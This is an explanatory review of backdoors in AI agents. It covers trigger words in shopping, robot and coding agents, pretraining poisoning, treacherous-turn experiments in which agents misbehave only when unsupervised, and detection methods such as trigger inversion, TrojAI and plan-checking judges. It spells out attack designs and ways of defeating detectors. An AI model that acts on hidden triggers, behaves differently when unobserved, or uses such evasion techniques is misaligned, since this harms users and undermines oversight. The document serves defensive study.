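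Further training on 1,000 ordinary games raised the agent's win rate after the trigger by 7 to 15 percentage points in three of the four games and lowered it by 5 in the fourth. The researchers think the agent could not unlearn the losing policy because the trigger seldom appears in normal play.

In games with several players, an agent can also sabotage its own team. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one of four agents that had to surround a moving target, so that it stopped one step short of closing the circle. But the team reaches that point whenever it is about to succeed, so an ordinary test would reveal the fault, whereas it would miss a well-hidden backdoor.

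### The treacherous turn

A trigger can also be a change in the agent's own power. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a scenario in which an AI system cooperates with people while they can still stop it and pursues its own aims once they cannot. TrojAI's test team investigated whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce similar behaviour in a small environment, and reported the results in Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

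Michaël Trazzi had adapted the environment from an example by Stuart Armstrong based on a Zelda video game. An agent called Link earns hearts by bringing jewels to a shopkeeper. Link could get hearts faster by operating the shopkeeper's heart machine himself, but the shopkeeper punishes this heavily. Link has a bow that kills the shopkeeper only half the time, and he loses the equivalent of ten hearts if he misses. After 100 of the 200 steps, he receives a bow that never misses. The most rewarding plan is to work honestly until he gets this bow, then kill the shopkeeper and take over the machine.

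Trazzi's own agent did learn this plan. It used tabular Q-learning, an older method that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. The environment was the same every time, so the agent could memorise one successful series of moves. It failed completely if anything changed, such as its starting position. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore see it as a highly simplified version of the turn.

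The researchers adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper always earned more reward once Link had the better bow, then varied the layout and trained neural networks. None of the agents learned to switch to killing him, because once they had learned to deliver jewels, they stopped trying other things.

The researchers easily planted the same behaviour by using the better bow as a trigger. They trained agents in two kinds of run. In one, Link never had the bow and earned rewards only for delivering jewels. In the other, he had it from the start and earned rewards only for taking over the machine. The agents behaved as intended in all tests without the bow and in 97% to 100% of tests with it from the start. When Link received the bow partway through, the rate was 88%, or 75% for a version trained from a restricted set of starting positions. These rates may be lower because the agents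 had never practised switching during a run. Networks that learned by imitating a scripted player did about as well, behaving as intended in 89% of the tests where the bow arrived late.

The planted agents show that a small network can represent this behaviour, and developers can use them to test detectors. They do not show that an agent would learn to conceal its aims by itself. A planted agent responds to the bow much as a classifier responds to a yellow square, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it plans to deceive anyone. No agent developed the turn naturally, but this is not very reassuring, because these agents learned by trial and error and stopped exploring before they found the better plan. A system that could work out the consequences of a plan without trying it would not face the same obstacle.

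Ashcraft and colleagues obtained a similar result in a second environment, taken from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In this environment, an agent can take a shortcut to its goal but is punished for it if a supervisor is present. When the supervisor was present in a random half of the training runs, the agents learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, and they did so in every test. Ashcraft and colleagues count this as a planted backdoor.

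Yet Leike and colleagues had built the same 50% chance and the same punishment into the original environment to test ordinary agents. The two standard learning algorithms they tried maximised the visible reward quite well but did poorly on a hidden measure of safe behaviour, in this test and three related ones. Ordinary training can therefore make an agent's behaviour depend on supervision, without any attacker, if the rewards favour it and the agent experiences both conditions often enough. This still falls short of Bostrom's scenario, because the agent took the shortcut openly during training, and anyone who checked the unsupervised runs would have noticed.

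## How can words switch the behaviour of an agent that acts on text?

The backdoored agents in the grid worlds and Atari games observed squares, pixels or laser readings. Many newer agents are built on a language model. They read an instruction and act on it by calling a program, clicking a link or moving a robot arm. Their trigger can be a word, so an attacker doesn't need a sticker or access to a sensor. The simplest case is a language model that only reads and writes text.

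### Rare words and ordinary phrases

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Training links a trigger word to the attacker's output much as it linked the yellow square to "speed limit". Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction the model has learned, and notes that people also call such models "sleeper agents".

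An attacker can choose a rare word, such as the nonsense string "tq", or an ordinary one. The slope formula shows why a rare word is easier to learn. For a training text that contains the word, the slope is p − y, where p is the probability of the attacker's output and y is 1 for a poisoned text and 0 for an ordinary one. If nothing else distinguishes the two kinds of text, training settles where the slopes add up to zero:

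n_poisoned · (p − 1) + n_ordinary · p = 0

p = n_poisoned / (n_poisoned + n_ordinary)

A nonsense word almost never occurs in ordinary text, so p, the fraction of training texts containing the word that are poisoned, approaches 1. If a common word occurs in 100 poisoned texts and 300 ordinary ones, p is only 0.25, and the ordinary texts train the model to behave normally when it sees the word.

A rare trigger word stands out. A person reading the request may wonder what "tq" means, and a filter that looks for improbable words can catch it. An ordinary word attracts no attention, but people will use it without knowing it is a trigger. If the word occurs in one request in 500 and the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, the backdoor will activate by accident about 20 times a day, and somebody will eventually investigate.

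A trigger phrase made of several ordinary words is a compromise, because each word is common but the combination is rare. The TrojAI programme used "mercury laboratory thermometer", which a chemist might write but few other people would. The phrase was discovered because the model tended to complete it.

This behaviour arises because language models are trained to predict the next token, and the poisoned texts repeat the same three words in the same order. Unless the training procedure skips those words, the model learns the phrase as well as the response to it. Suppose a clean model gives "laboratory" a probability of 0.001 after "mercury", and "thermometer" a probability of 0.2 after "mercury laboratory". The probability that it completes the phrase is 0.001 · 0.2 = 0.0002. If the poisoned model's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, it completes the phrase with probability 0.45, more than 2,000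 times as high. An investigator who prompts the poisoned model with "mercury" will often see the entire trigger. A backdoored image classifier cannot reveal its trigger this way because it outputs labels, not pictures.

Reese and colleagues warn that an abstract concept or the context of a conversation can serve as a text trigger, just as a fixed string can. Conceptual and contextual triggers have no set wording for a filter to catch or for the model to complete.

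### One instruction, step by step

A text-driven agent reads an instruction or other text and then takes a series of actions. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, write its choice at step t as

aₜ ~ π(a | q, Hₜ₋₁)

Here q is the instruction and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations at all earlier steps. The sign ~ means that the agent picks its action at random, with the probabilities that the policy π gives.

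Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a blue cotton shirt under $40.

1. The agent reads this instruction together with its system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer.
2. It chooses an action, a search for "blue cotton shirt".
3. The shop returns a page of results. This is the observation, and the software adds it to the history.
4. The agent reads the instruction, its own search and the results, and chooses its next action, a click on one of the shirts.

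The cycle repeats until the agent buys something. The model reads all this text before every action, so a trigger anywhere in it can change what the agent does next.

To put a trigger in the user's request, an attacker has to write the request, get someone to paste in prepared text, or rely on a word that users write anyway. A trigger in the system prompt would affect every task, because the agent reads that prompt each time. A trigger can also be in something the agent encounters during a task, such as a product description, a file or a date. The attacker then needs no contact with the user and may only have to control a page that the agent visits. A prompt injection can be put in the same places, but unlike a trigger word such as "tq", it would also work on a copy of the model without the backdoor.

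The history also makes it easier for a brief trigger to have a lasting effect. A text-driven agent rereads the trigger in its history at every step, and would lose it only if the software cut or summarised that history when it grew long. The grid-world agent with LSTM memory sometimes lost its record of the patch.

Observations can also affect an agent during training. Developers often train a new agent on recordings of an older agent at work. If a malicious web page misleads the older agent, the recording of its mistake can become training data for the new one.

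### A shopping agent that buys something else

Qiu and colleagues planted backdoors in agents that use WebShop, a simulated online shop. The attack needed three signals in order, first a word in the user's request and then particular text on each of two pages. In the main experiment, the word was "tq" and the agent's hidden goal was to buy the most expensive item. Each wrong action led the agent to the page with the next signal.

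The researchers tested four language models on 393 runs. With the complete chain, the models took the attacker's action 97% to 100% of the time, averaged over the three steps. When part of the chain was missing, they almost never did.

For one model, the researchers also compared a second rare string, "cf", with the ordinary word "exactly". "cf" steered the agent to items in a certain price range, and "exactly" steered it to a particular brand. Both worked in every test. False activations averaged 2% for "cf" and 0% for "exactly", so the ordinary word did slightly better, although Qiu and colleagues write that the rare string separated triggered from normal behaviour slightly more sharply. Nearly all the false activations came when the first two signals were present and the third was missing. In that situation, the "cf" agent still took the last wrong action 20% of the time. The two agents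 also had different goals and different signals on the pages, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the words themselves.

An ordinary request containing "exactly" could still trigger the backdoor by accident. The 0% is the rate of wrong actions when some part of the chain was missing, but a customer who wants a shelf "exactly 80 cm wide" supplies the whole first signal. The agent's first wrong action can then lead it to the second signal, and so on. Measuring this risk would require giving the agent ordinary requests that happen to contain the word.

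The backdoor did not always make the agents worse at ordinary shopping tasks. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each version completed.

| Model | Original | Trained on clean examples | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 | 56 | 68 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 18 | 10 |

A customer who compared the three versions of AgentLM by this score would choose the backdoored one. The backdoored versions of the first two models also handled faults better. When the shop's first response was blank, the backdoored AgentEvol completed 78% of tasks, the cleanly trained version completed 55%, and the original completed none.

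This is probably because the poisoned training data included broken chains, for which the correct action was to go back. These examples made the trigger more selective, as TrojAI's correctly labelled patches on the wrong signs did, and also taught the agent to recover from unexpected pages. A developer could presumably get the same benefit by training on such examples without adding a backdoor, but the study included no agent trained that way for comparison.

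Qiu and colleagues present the greater robustness as a paradox of their attack, but it appeared in only two of the four models, AgentLM and AgentEvol, which had already been trained for this shop. The other two had not, and their backdoored versions did worse than their cleanly trained versions.

A version for a model that also takes images gave less consistent results. Its success rate at the third step is 75% in the study's detailed figures but 100% in the summary.

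### Words and objects as triggers for robots

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its backdoor trigger can be in the text, in the scene or in both. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared these three types of trigger on three such models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks.

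The text trigger was the word "magic" between asterisks, added to the instruction. The visual trigger was a popcorn container in the scene. An attack counted as a success only if, with the trigger present, the robot abandoned its task and carried out a particular long series of movements that the attacker had chosen. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Text trigger | Visual trigger | Both |
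|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 86.35 | 50.35 | 75.35 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.68 | 46.78 | 51.63 |
| π0-fast | 55.00 | 41.50 | 48.23 |
| Average | 66.68 | 46.21 | 58.40 |

The text trigger worked better than the visual one in all 12 combinations of model and task set. One probable reason is that the word produces the same tokens in every run and at every step, while the container's appearance depends on where it stands, and the robot's arm can hide it. The bright pixel on the handwritten digits had the same advantage over the sticker on a road sign.

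The instruction also tells these models which task to do, so a text trigger enters through the input that already switches their behaviour. The LIBERO-Goal task set provides some evidence for this, because its ten tasks use the same objects in the same layout and differ only in the instruction. On this set, the text trigger worked on OpenVLA in every test, while the visual trigger worked in only 5.3%. This gap alone accounts for almost 8 of the 20 points between the two averages. But neither trigger worked often on π0-fast in the same tasks (11.7% for text and 2.2% for visual), so the explanation is incomplete.

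It is less clear why two triggers together should work worse than text alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two kinds of input during training. But text alone did better in only seven of the 12 combinations, while both triggers together did better in four and one was a tie. The study also gives two different averages for π0-fast with both triggers, 48% and 43%, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

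An ordinary word was enough when the hidden goal was much simpler. Li and colleagues repeated an older attack in which the trigger makes the robot open its gripper. The word "carefully" succeeded 94.9% of the time on average, and a red dot in the image 88.3%. The text trigger again did better, but only because of SpatialVLA; the word and the dot did about equally well on the other two models.

*FlowHijack* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models that use flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth movement. It takes a different view of text triggers because it considers these models only weakly responsive to subtle changes in the text.

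The word "subtle" may partly explain it. An asterisked "magic" is conspicuous because no normal instruction contains it. "Carefully" is much subtler, but it only had to produce one simple action.

The models also differ in how they produce movements. The three in *AttackVLA* represent movements as tokens and predict them much as a language model predicts words. In a flow-matching model, the text has to influence a separate process that generates continuous movements, which might weaken the effect of one word. The results for π0-fast, a token-based relative of a flow-matching model, give this idea only weak support. It had the lowest success with text, but also with objects.

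The most general explanation is that one claim may concern clean models and the other poisoned ones. A clean model can ignore small changes in wording because they have never mattered to its task, but poisoned training makes one of them matter. Similarly, a clean digit classifier ignores a bright pixel in the corner, yet a few thousand poisoned images are enough to make it respond to that pixel. If this is right, weak responses in a clean model are poor evidence that a text backdoor would fail. Training both kinds of model with the same word and the same target would settle the question.

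Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using the π0-fast model and both triggers, a blue cube and the word "magic". The robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials. That is well below the best results in simulation, but not far below the 60% of ordinary tasks that the same robot completed.

### A trigger word in a kitchen robot's plan

Some robots use a language model only for planning. The model turns an instruction such as "make coffee" into a list of steps, and other software carries them out. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in such planners.

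In their scenario, the language model runs on a central server and nobody tampers with it. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a short list of trained numbers that is sent to the model with the instruction and adapts the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work. The backdoor is in the soft prompt, so inspecting the model's weights would not reveal it. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and might use one from a third party.

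The researchers tested seven language models, each with two trigger words. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the plan included all the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger word, 99.4% to 100% of the plans contained no harmful steps.

They also ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator to see whether the backdoor affected normal work. The average success rate of all five models was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it, but results on individual tasks changed greatly in both directions. With the backdoor, Llama-2-7B's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. A customer who cared about one task could notice a difference, even if it would not point to a backdoor.

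An experiment with more trigger words showed that a rare word is not always a precise trigger. When the researchers picked ten trigger words by hand, as earlier studies had done, words that were not triggers also produced a harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The rate fell to 2.5% when they chose the words with an optimisation method.

Al Nahian and colleagues explain that the hand-picked words had nothing in common, so the model could not tell them apart from other words and may have learned that any word in the trigger's position was a trigger. This fits the results for image patches, where a position that never changed during training became part of the trigger. The optimised words shared a pattern that the model could recognise. The 40.3% false activation rate with 20 hand-picked words fits this explanation less well, because one would expect a larger and more varied set to make the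 confusion worse.

The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a real robot, an arm on a Segway base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. The instruction was "serve apple herical", with "herical" as the trigger. The robot's plan began normally by putting the apple on a cutting board, but its last step was to cut the hand. Patel describes a similar demonstration in which the letters "CF" at the end of a command redirected the robot from a plastic apple to a model hand. These demonstrations show that a robot can carry out such a plan, but they don't measure how often it would succeed.

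### Checking the plan

A defender could look for suspicious words in the instruction. Li and colleagues asked another language model to judge whether an instruction contained a trigger, but this reduced the attack's success on OpenVLA only from 75% to 55%. A defender could also ignore the instruction and look at what the robot is about to do, which does not require knowing the trigger.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the Binghamton group, describes a defence of this second kind that uses a separate, trusted language model as a judge. The system first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room, then goes through the plan one action at a time. The judge decides whether each action is harmful, given everything that has happened so far. If it isn't, a second call to a language model updates the record of where things are and what state they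 are in.

The record matters because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. In Patel's example, a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away. Throwing away a box is normally fine, so the judge can identify the harm only if the record shows what is inside.

Altaweel and colleagues tested the defence on plans for household tasks. They started with 750 harmless plans and inserted harmful behaviours such as putting a metal fork in a microwave or pouring detergent into a coffee maker. The harmful steps came one after another in the easy cases, while at least five harmless steps separated them in the hardest cases.

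The table compares PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once. It gives recall, the percentage of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision, the percentage of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 96.3 | 75.4 |
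| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 68.9 |

For these three models, the more elaborate method found no more harmful plans than the simpler one and raised many more false alarms. Looking at one action at a time made the judges flag too much. They flagged a robot for walking towards a rubbish bin, before it had thrown anything away, and they classed wasteful actions, such as discarding clean towels, as dangerous.

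PROTEA helped more with three models that were initially worse at the task. LLaMA3.3-70B found 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7% when they were shown the whole plan. They missed more when the harmful steps were far apart. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30 points on the harder plans, and the step-by-step record helped further. Plans that disposed of keys, wallets or phones remained the hardest to catch. All six judges are older models, and current ones may need less help to follow a long plan.

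False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in this test, because almost all real plans are harmless. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful plans and 5% of harmless ones, and one plan in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 plans, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, so users would soon stop taking them seriously.

The researchers also wrote the harmful behaviours themselves and inserted them by hand or with a language model's help, rather than using plans from a backdoored planner. The defence would probably catch an openly dangerous plan, such as one to cut someone's hand. It is less likely to detect a backdoor whose effect looks harmless, like the shopping agent's preference for one brand.

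### Coding agents

A coding agent writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer, so a trigger can do damage outside the conversation. The poisoned datasets and checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues warn about can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code.

An attacker can plant a backdoor before a language model is trained to act as an agent. Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and developers then train them further for a particular job. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned a small fraction of 1% of the text used in the first stage. The second stage, which turned the models into agents that work through a command line, used clean data. The finished agents still ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

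Success increased with model size and reached about 92% for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Larger models are generally better at memorising things they have seen only rarely, which would explain the trend. But the experiment covered just three sizes, all small by current standards, so the results for much larger agents could differ.

An attacker with access to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without training the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2026 demonstration in which the researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one example, a change of date activated the backdoor during a routine task, and the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code with its existing permissions.

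Normal tests miss the change partly because the altered neurons are dormant. Ordinary inputs hardly activate these neurons, so altering them has little effect on ordinary behaviour.

An attacker could access the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models a company develops for itself are also exposed. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

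Such edits leave traces. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous weights, although reliable detection still depends on a comparison with the original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an implant changes a few groups of weights a lot. Pogorelec lists the company's advice to defenders:

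- Compare every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update.
- Keep track of where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since.
- Add tests that look for hidden triggers, and have advanced agents inspect the weights.
- Give an agent only the permissions it needs, and run the code it writes in an isolated environment.
- Restrict its outgoing network traffic.
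- Require a person's approval for actions with serious consequences, such as running commands or changing permissions.

The first two measures suit the attack that Microsoft demonstrated, because that attacker edits a model whose clean original still exists. They would not help against the poisoning in Zhang's experiment, because the original model already contains the backdoor and a comparison would show only the changes from legitimate training. The limits on what the agent may do apply in both cases, since an agent that cannot reach an unknown server cannot download an attacker's program from it.

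## How can a backdoor be found before a model is used?

Comparing a model with its original, as Microsoft advises, requires a clean original, which most buyers don't have. They may have the training data, a few clean examples, or a collection of similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored, and the choice of method depends on which of these they have.

| What the inspector has | What they can do | What has to be true |
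|---|---|---|
| The model and its training data | Look for examples that the network processes differently from others with the same label | The poisoned examples are distinct and numerous enough to stand out |
| The model and some clean examples | Search for a small input change that forces one output | The trigger is small and works on most inputs |
| The model and many labelled reference models | Train a detector to tell clean weights from backdoored ones | The new model resembles the reference models |
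| The model and its original | Compare the weights | The original is clean |

Checks on live inputs are a separate kind of protection, since they begin only when the model is in use.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion uses a trained model to search for the smallest input change that forces one output. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed a version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. They assumed that the inspector has the network and some correctly labelled clean images, but has never seen the trigger or any poisoned image.

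To make a clean network label every picture as "speed limit", someone would have to alter a large part of each picture, because the alteration has to outweigh the octagons, triangles and other features that the network recognises. In a network with a yellow-square backdoor, adding the square is enough. Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that turns images of all other classes into class t, and let |Tₜ| be the size of a trigger planted for that class. Then

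δₜ ≤ |Tₜ|

Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so δₜ should be much smaller for the target class than for any other class.

The search reuses the patch formula, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. During training, the images are fixed and the algorithm adjusts the weights. In trigger inversion, the weights are fixed and the algorithm adjusts the mask m and the pattern Δ. For each class t, it looks for the m and Δ that minimise

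loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the network f labels the altered images as t. In the second, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid 3×3 patch has a size of 9. Without this term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and every class would have a solution of that kind. The number λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the result still worked on more than 99% of the clean images.

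Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can calculate whether a slightly stronger or weaker mask at each pixel would lower the total, and then adjust the mask slightly in that direction.

### When is a mask too small?

The search always finds some mask for every class, including in a clean network, so the inspector needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is suspiciously small. Suppose a network has ten classes and the masks have these sizes:

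60, 62, 58, 65, 61, 59, 63, 60, 64, 12

The median is 60.5. The distances from the median are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 48.5, and the median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2.0. Wang and colleagues define the outlier score, which they call the anomaly index, as

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The last class scores 48.5 / (1.4826 × 2.0), or about 16.4, and the class with a mask of 65 scores 1.5. An inspector flags a class as backdoored if it scores above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so only the last class is flagged.

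The mean and standard deviation would be less useful here. The mean is 56.4 and the standard deviation 14.9, so the small mask is only 3.0 standard deviations below the mean. The mask itself inflates the standard deviation, which makes it look less unusual, whereas one extreme value hardly affects a median.

A threshold of 2 is rather low. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. If the mask sizes of a clean ten-class network followed that curve independently, the chance that at least one class would be flagged is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. A small mask can also come from a pattern that nobody planted.

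### Six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square that covered 1% to 2% of the image. The other two recognised 2,622 faces and came from another team. That team had designed its triggers to produce the strongest possible response in chosen neurons, and they covered 7% of the image.

All six backdoored networks had an outlier score above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The result was the same when the researchers ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training images. However, the test was small, particularly since the two networks from the other team had the same clean original.

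The table compares the size of each real trigger with the size of the one the search recovered.

| Network | Real trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 classes | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 classes | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

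Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, so each was at least roughly as effective as the original. In the first four networks, the recovered triggers also appeared in the right corner and looked similar to the originals. They were smaller because the search removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape.

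The triggers recovered from the last two networks appeared in different parts of the image from the real ones and looked quite different. Wang and colleagues think that strengthening particular neurons also affects others, so that many patterns can activate the backdoor and the search finds the smallest. A small mask is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but it may not show what the real trigger looks like.

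The method identified backdoored networks more clearly than it identified their target classes. It flagged the right class each time, but it also flagged 23 harmless classes in the network for 1,283 faces and one in the network with the square trigger. Chance alone cannot explain the 23 false flags. A bell curve predicts about 29 among 1,283 classes, but the clean version of the same network had none.

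The search is also slow. It took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces, and could take up to 17 days for the largest networks. Wang and colleagues noticed that the most suspicious classes usually emerged after about ten steps, so they stopped the search early and completed it only for the top 100 classes and 100 random others, which they used to estimate the normal range. This cut the time to 1.3 hours. A later method, K-Arm, selects which class to work on after each step, based on how small the class's mask is and how fast it is shrinking. According to Reese and colleagues, this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

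### Triggers that the search misses

A large trigger defeats the outlier test because its mask is no longer unusually small. On traffic signs, the test failed when the white square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. On a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image. They explain that a network with more classes needs a larger change to push every image into a clean class, so a larger trigger can still look small by comparison.

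The statistical test can miss backdoors when a network has several. In the ten-class example, suppose five masks have sizes from 12 to 16 and the other five are 58, 60, 61, 62 and 65. The median is then 37 and the MAD 23.5, so the mask of 12 scores only 0.7. In the traffic-sign network, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a person who looked at the masks could have spotted the backdoors.

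If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. The researchers confirmed this using nine white squares, each in a different place on the traffic signs, as triggers.

Class-conditional triggers are harder to find because a patch that works only on stop signs does not turn every image into the target class. The inspector can run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, and this worked in a test on a digit network with one such backdoor. But 43 classes require 1,806 searches, and 1,283 classes require more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each.

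Some triggers have no compact mask, such as the sepia filter in the TrojAI models. Reese and colleagues describe a method, UNICORN, that therefore searches for a transformation of the image as well as the mask and pattern. It might find a trigger that makes a small change to the image's frequencies but affects all of its pixels. On eight kinds of attack, the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average.

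Gradient-based searches can find a trigger step by step because, in most backdoored networks, a pattern close to the trigger already has some effect. One of the TrojAI teams showed that an attacker can defeat these searches by training the backdoor so that near matches have no effect.

### Looking for poisoned examples

An inspector who has the training data can look for poisoned examples in it. Activation clustering does this one label at a time. The inspector runs all the training images labelled "speed limit" through the network, records the activity in the last layer before the scores, and uses an algorithm to divide the results into two groups. The network labels real speed-limit signs by the number on them and poisoned stop signs by the yellow square. If these features produce different activity, the poisoned images end up in their own group.

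Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, rely on a similar difference but don't divide the images into groups. For one label, the inspector finds the direction v in which the activity h varies most from image to image, and gives each image the score

((h − average h) · v)²

Suppose 95 clean images lie near 0 along this direction and 5 poisoned ones lie near 10. The average is 0.5. Each image's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean images score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The inspector then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network.

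The fraction of images that are poisoned matters because the poisoned images have to determine the direction v. Shifting a fraction ε of the images by a distance d adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the shift. With d = 10, that is 4.75 when 5% of the images are poisoned, but only 0.025 when one in 4,000 is. If the clean images have a variance of 1 in other directions, the poisoned images determine v in the first case but have too little effect to do so in the second.

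Both methods need the complete training data, so a buyer who receives only the finished model cannot use them. They are better suited to developers who collect data from sources they don't fully trust.

### Classifier methods on an Atari agent

Kiourti and colleagues ran the search by Wang and colleagues on the backdoored agents they had trained to play Breakout, treating each of the game's four actions as a class. For the agent with the targeted backdoor, the search recovered a pattern close to the grey patch in the corner. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no outlier score. With only four actions, a median would be of little use for identifying an unusually small mask.

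For the agent with the untargeted backdoor, the search returned a different pattern for each of the four actions, and none of them was the trigger. The search is designed to find a pattern that almost always produces the same action. The untargeted trigger makes the agent choose at random, so it produces any given action only about a quarter of the time and is a poor solution for all four.

Activation clustering failed even on the targeted backdoor. The altered states, only 0.025% of those seen in training, were too few to form a group. Kiourti and colleagues then tried a sample in which 10% of the states contained the trigger, but when they divided it into two groups, the triggered states were mixed with clean ones in one of the groups.

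Sorting the states into two groups seems to have failed because a clean agent can choose the same action for more than one reason. A Breakout player might move left to reach the ball in one situation and to get into position in another. The algorithm put those two cases in separate groups, which left no group for the triggered states. With three groups, the triggered states separated from the rest, but the researchers could tell only because they knew which states they had altered. A real inspector would not know how many groups to use or which one was suspicious.

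They ruled out spectral signatures by argument, without testing them. An inspector can remove the suspicious images and retrain an image classifier on the rest. An agent would have to return to the environment for new experience, which the attacker may still control. It can't retrain on the stored states instead, because they don't come with correct actions.

An agent with continuous actions, such as a robot that can set its motors to any value in a range, has no list of classes to search through. Kiourti and colleagues noted in 2019 that all the defences they knew of depended on such a list.

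### TrojAI's hidden test sets

Each of these tests used a handful of models, and the researchers knew which ones had a backdoor. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, was much larger and had stricter conditions. Reese and colleagues report that its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. More than 28,000 others missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus.

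The programme ran in rounds, each on one task, such as classifying images or answering questions about a text. Most rounds had three sets of models:

- a public training set, with labels showing which models had a backdoor;
- a test set on the servers of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the competing teams never saw;
- a second hidden set, the holdout set, for checking whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors to the test set.

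The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran without a network connection. It published the scores on a leaderboard that was also open to researchers outside the programme. If the organisers had given teams the test models, the teams could have examined them by hand, and the scores would not have measured an automatic method.

The first image round, in June 2020, offered 1,000 models for training detectors. The organisers later reduced the number to encourage detectors that needed fewer examples. The first round with large language models, in April 2024, had 12 models for training and 12 for testing.

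Each detector estimated the probability that a given model had a backdoor. The organisers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 2.3, but a probability of 0.999 incurs 6.9 for the same mistake. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.69. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find backdoors.

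The organisers therefore switched to a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In August 2020, one detector had an AUC of 0.71, better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than it would have got by always giving a probability of 0.5.

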